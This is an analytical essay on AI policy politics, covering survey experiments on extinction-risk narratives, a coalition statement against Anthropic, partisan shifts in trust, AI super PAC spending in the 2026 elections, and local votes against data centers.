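Many in the ethics camp say that the safety camp's talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this accusation in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.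 Everyone then rated various risks.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause. In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

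In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously welcomed the finding but attacked Hoes for referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The writer thought her wording showed that any bias she had was against the finding. Considering motive in this way is sensible, because a result deserves somewhat more trust when the person reporting it didn't want it.

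The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they do not show whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The charge that extinction talk feeds hype and investment also needs more than a correlation to support it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers this charge and suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

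Some safety advocates think the popular accusation that worrying about extinction distracts from other AI harms is really about status. They note that nobody says concern about police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same people usually raise both. With AI, in their view, different groups raise the two concerns, so taking extinction seriously would raise the standing of one group and its other beliefs, and lower that of the other group and its beliefs.

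The best answer to this compares extinction by AI to demonic possession. If newspapers were full of stories about police officers possessed by demons, a police reformer who didn't believe in demons would sincerely call the stories a distraction from corruption. Many in the ethics camp think of rogue AI in roughly this way, so their complaint about distraction makes sense given their beliefs, whether or not they also resent the other camp's success.

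### A statement with unlikely allies

On November 18, 2026, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation," and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

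The signers included the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the best-known accelerationist movement. Émile Torres, who campaigns against the ideologies that critics attribute to the safety camp, signed alongside several of that camp's leaders. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying they "disagree on almost everything."

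Hanson's supporters can cite the statement as a very strong example. It proposes no law, and its signers would struggle to agree on one, but they all want to lower the reputation of the same rival. Even the charge of "self-serving regulation" can mean different things to different signers. Accelerationists complain that established companies like Anthropic use safety talk to get rules that shut out smaller competitors, while the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

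But people can agree that a company's conduct contradicts its words without agreeing on what governments should do about AI. Anyone who wanted to warn investors would also have chosen that week. The criticism wasn't new either. Justen describes a long argument within the safety camp between people who call Anthropic hypocritical and people who think a cautious company at the frontier can do essential research and set standards for its rivals.

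A version of Cohen's welfare experiment could help separate the two readings. Researchers could describe a company's safety promises and its lobbying, attribute them to either Anthropic or a competitor, and see whether people's judgments depended on which company was named. They would have to give both companies the same reputation for safety, since the signers' complaint is that Anthropic exploits its reputation.

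### What a motive can explain

Hanson says his claim accuses no one, but people in these disputes often treat claims about motives as accusations. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes factions that use coded language and warns that lawmakers who miss the subtext may also miss the real consequences. That advice is reasonable if lawmakers apply it to everyone, because a safety researcher can gain standing by warning of extinction, an ethics researcher by calling the warning hype, and an economist by saying that both are seeking status.

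A motive matters when we have to take somebody's word, though it doesn't refute an argument. If a company reports tests that nobody else can repeat, its interest in the result is a good reason for caution. Once the company publishes its data, we can check it instead.

A motive explains behavior only if it predicts something that sincere belief would not. A researcher who thinks rogue AI is impossible would criticize the safety camp with or without a desire for status, so her criticism is weak evidence of her motive. Her motive would be clearer if she dropped a proposal after the other camp adopted it, or excused an ally for something she had condemned in an opponent.

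The "Baptists and bootleggers" reading attributes some positions to financial motives. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase for laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could then sell more. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied it to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that regulation will prevent disaster, and the bootleggers are company executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction also benefits companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors and recruits, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance.

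This reading is easier to test than one based on status, because we can work out who would profit from a rule. It predicts that companies will support regulations that burden their rivals more than themselves and drop the subject when a bill threatens their own profits. A status reading predicts that people will sometimes stick to their side's position even when it loses them money. Andreessen's argument also applies to himself, since his firm invests in AI startups and stands to gain if the government leaves them alone, but that doesn't make him wrong about the executives.

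### Pulling the rope sideways

If coalitions fight mainly over status, someone who cares about policy might do best to avoid their fights. Hanson gave this advice in 2007 in *Policy Tug-O-War*. He imagines policy as a space with thousands of dimensions, and says people argue about only a few, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson thinks this reflects how people form coalitions more than which policies matter.

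Each familiar dispute is like a tug-of-war. Joining a team and pulling shows loyalty, but one more person barely moves the rope and has little reason to be confident about which way it should go. Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways. On taxes, that could mean asking whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, rather than arguing over the overall rate. Few people will resist, and few will have considered the question, so there is more chance of finding an improvement. He admits that such proposals attract less support and attention, and that people on both sides will suspect their author of disloyalty.

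Hanson's proposals for foom liability and job-loss insurance are sideways pulls of this kind. When the White House asked for his views, though, he argued for less regulation because he expected his audience to treat any subtler answer as a yes to regulation. This was consistent with his 2007 advice, which recommended pulling sideways only to people who can find a suitable audience.

Some AI safety writers conclude that their movement should stay strictly nonpartisan. Their best argument follows from Cohen's results. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, many supporters of the other will oppose it whatever the proposals contain, and each new government could undo what the last one did. A nonpartisan movement can also find allies across the political spectrum. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to punish states for regulating AI, after the right-wing populist Steve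 Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren had both opposed it. Bristow and colleagues likewise warn that partisan politics could turn disagreements about AI into culture wars and leave regulation deadlocked.

Those who want a party or a mass movement reply that good ideas alone won't beat the powerful opponents of large reforms. Hanson's own record helps their case. An admirer wrote on Econlib (2012) that policymakers had consistently ignored the unconventional policies Hanson had spent decades proposing. The Senate vote was also only a defensive victory. In December 2025, President Trump achieved part of what the Senate had refused by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that safety rules may need an organized public to survive industry lobbying.

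To build such a movement, the safety camp might have to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. But a coalition built around those issues may not want the policies that safety researchers want, and it may be hard to control. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center and woke to find bullet holes in his home and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." It also reports that AI is rising in importance to the public faster than any other issue, which leaves fewer questions on which no coalition has taken a side.

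A movement can be nonpartisan and still pull hard in the main policy tug-of-war, as Bannon and Warren showed. Whether it also needs a party probably depends on the reform. Whistleblower protection has few organized opponents, and a party's endorsement might only create more. A limit on how quickly companies may build more powerful AI would cost their investors a lot of money, and those investors would fight it even if its supporters never mentioned a party.

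## Do voters and campaign money treat AI as the claim predicts?

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans and Democrats traded places on whether they trust the US government to regulate AI. Of all the polling on AI, this result fits Hanson's claim best. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey of American adults from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with one from February 2026, under Donald Trump. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly." These percentages had little or no confidence:

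| | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2024 | 70 | 54 | 62 |
| Government, 2026 | 61 | 74 | 67 |
| Companies, 2024 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Companies, 2026 | 53 | 65 | 59 |

Each party's figures include people who lean toward it.

In 2024, distrust of the government on AI was 16 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but two years later it was 13 points higher among Democrats. Hanson's thesis predicts a reversal like this when the presidency changes hands, but AI policy changed too. The Washington Times (2026) describes the administration as focusing on deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness, and as having reversed earlier federal oversight. A Democrat who wanted that oversight had good reason to lose confidence in the government, regardless of which party ended it.

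The Republican figures are harder to explain by policy alone. Republicans' distrust fell by 9 points while the government was removing rules, which makes sense if they think light regulation works best, but not if they want more regulation. The election didn't change who ran the AI companies, yet the gap between the parties on the question about those companies grew from 1 point to 12.

The Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies, shows a similar movement. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans, so the newspaper overstates the change when it writes that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies.

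The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, when its gap was only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If people judged companies mainly by their own side's quarrels, Democrats should have liked Anthropic much more than Republicans did. But Republicans may have liked Anthropic more than Democrats did before the quarrel, as with its competitors, and the quarrel may have closed that gap. We can't tell without a score from an earlier year.

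### Agreement about the rules

People divide much less along political lines over AI rules than over the government that makes them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents rated their agreement "that AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the whole sample, neither political ideology nor trust in government made a difference to the answers.

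Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and set either national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for the other two choices. Left-right ideology made no difference here either. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, as we would expect if they cared about results.

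An average over seven countries could hide a gap between American parties, and left and right don't mean the same thing in China as in the United States. A more serious limitation is that none of the proposals named a party as its backer. Cohen's liberal students also preferred the generous welfare plan until they learned which party backed it. So people have views on AI policy when nobody tells them what their side thinks, but we don't know whether they would keep those views after learning their party's position.

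Some Republican politicians have kept their views on AI after hearing President Trump's. Nearly all Republican senators joined the 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to leave states free to regulate AI. In 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Fiefia stayed defiant, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate. His voters evidently didn't treat Trump's position on AI as a test of loyalty, though one state race is weak evidence.

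Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment that would vary people's loyalties directly. It would ask 600 to 800 people what they expect from AI, then have them reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group, or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social problems. If people with the same expectations divide the money differently after thinking about different groups, identity will have changed their priorities without changing their forecasts. Wang planned to finish on November 1, 2026, and the registration, last updated in September, contains no results. With 600 people, the experiment would probably miss effects smaller than moderate.

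### Ads for both sides

Campaign ads are evidence of what professionals think will move voters. Two networks of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) fought over AI in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national framework in place of state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By April, the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

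Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, whistleblower protections and continued state power to regulate AI. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the center of that network, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred spending its donations on elections.

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement. Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future paid for both, and had given $20 million each to a super PAC that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans. Public First's super PACs also supported Trump in an ad for the Republican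 Carlos De La Cruz and criticized him in one for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often leave it out.

Leading the Future had a reason to avoid mentioning AI: most voters are skeptical of it. The Gober ad came closest to the subject when it referred to technology investment that would help "defeat China," according to The Texas Tribune. Hiding an unpopular policy helps a candidate only if voters would hold that policy against them. On this reading, the omission is evidence that policy matters to voters.

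The same reasoning doesn't work for Public First, because its position is the popular one. Its consultants may have thought that voters cared more about other issues. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. A voter who cares about policy on prices and health care could sensibly ignore an ad about AI. That explains why the networks would choose another topic, though they could have advertised another policy instead. Some ads did promise to make life more affordable, but calling a candidate a MAGA warrior mostly tells voters whose side he is on.

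The donors seem to want policy. People who gave mainly to raise their own party's standing would be unlikely to pay to praise both parties. In terms of the formula for voting, a large donor is much more likely than a voter to affect the result, and often has more at stake. Suppose a law would cost an investor's companies $10 billion. A $50 million campaign pays for itself if it lowers the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point. An ordinary voter has far less influence, so voters give up less than donors do by being expressive.

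The donors' choices don't always fit their stated policies. Public First's network spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to helping write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state laws that the administration considers too burdensome, while Public First wants to preserve the states' authority. The network may have liked Mealer's other views or wanted a Republican ally.

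### The Bores primary

The networks spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan than on any other race. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law of the kind Leading the Future opposes. He had also worked for Palantir, a data analysis company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.

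Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores over ICE. One ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE," according to the New York politics outlet City & State (2026). CNN reporter David Wright quotes another line: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir, so he probably doesn't think that working there disqualifies anyone from office.

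Bores's campaign called the first ad's claims false and defamatory, and said he made plans to leave Palantir when it became clear that the company would let ICE use its technology for deportations. City & State points out that Palantir had worked with ICE since before he joined, and that people had publicly raised concerns about the contract for two years before he left. A Democrat who opposed deportations could therefore reasonably ask what his time there showed about his judgment. Whatever the donors' motive for paying for the ad, voters still had to decide whether its charge was fair.

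AI policy gave voters little reason to choose between the leading candidates. Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, Bores came second, and Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, but the seat still went to a supporter of AI regulation. Public First spent about $15 million for Bores, and Rogelberg puts the total from all safety-minded AI super PACs at $19 million.

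The spending makes more sense as a threat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians." A legislator who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect to become a target. If the attack on Bores made 50 legislators elsewhere each 10 percentage points less likely to sponsor an AI bill, spending on one primary would result in five fewer sponsors on average. This is signaling, but it signals a willingness to punish and is meant to change policy. Kovacevich thinks Public First wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of regulation, which would have sent legislators the opposite message.

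It is unclear whether the attack caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that the attack helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before it began. If Calvin is right, the industry's hostility won Bores more support than the law he had written, as Hanson would expect.

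### The November elections

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the whole campaign, mostly in primaries. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs give relatively small amounts to candidates who are sure to win, to reward their loyalty and improve the PACs’ win rate.

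The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Gioino (2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*) stresses that Trump had put Graham in her late brother's seat, and that she ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor. Voters evidently objected to something about Graham besides her party, but it could as easily have been Trump's choice of her as data centers.

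Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network had backed in close races lost. Public First's results show why it is hard to draw conclusions about AI from these races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists them race by race. The network, which wanted stronger AI safeguards, spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado and $960,000 to help a Republican through his primary in Alabama. Both Republicans lost to Democrats.

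Anger over data centers may have added to the Democratic wave, as Chow (2026) thinks it did in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although AI had ranked 29th among voters' concerns a few months earlier. These results can be consistent, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor while a ranking forces a choice, and because AI was becoming more important to voters. Voters may also have misjudged what influenced their vote, as Cohen's students misjudged what had shaped their opinions.

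Local ballot measures are a better test because voters decide on data centers without a party label on the question. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 such measures in November and went against data centers in 40. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

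Party loyalty can't explain all of the opposition to data centers, though voters may have followed the Democrats who campaigned against them. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Even if 55 percent of voters were Democrats and all of them were opposed, nearly half of the other voters must have been opposed too. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted data center permits in September, six weeks before he lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium.

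Many voters opposed data centers for practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to the list. People can judge these matters from experience, much as they can judge the water and electricity services that Hanson thinks governments run well.

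A local vote is also more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a resident of a small city has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding a close vote, and stopping the data center is worth $1,000 to them. Their vote is then worth 20 cents, or about 12,000 times what it would be worth in a presidential election with the same amount at stake. But 20 cents is still little enough that a selfish voter would give it up for the pleasure of making a gesture.

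Some of the opposition sounds like a gesture against an elite. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organizer, who said voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centers. But his complaint is also about policy, because Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion.

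A vote for or against a ban doesn't show whether people are worried about their bills or want to humble the technology companies. To separate the two motives, we would need to know on what terms voters would accept a data center. People worried about their bills should be willing to allow one that pays for its own power and grid connections, while people who want to humble the companies should refuse it on any terms. The one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have added a review of industrial projects in general, including data centers. Perhaps voters there found the rule less appealing because it wasn't aimed at technology companies, or perhaps they just didn't want to make it harder to build a factory.
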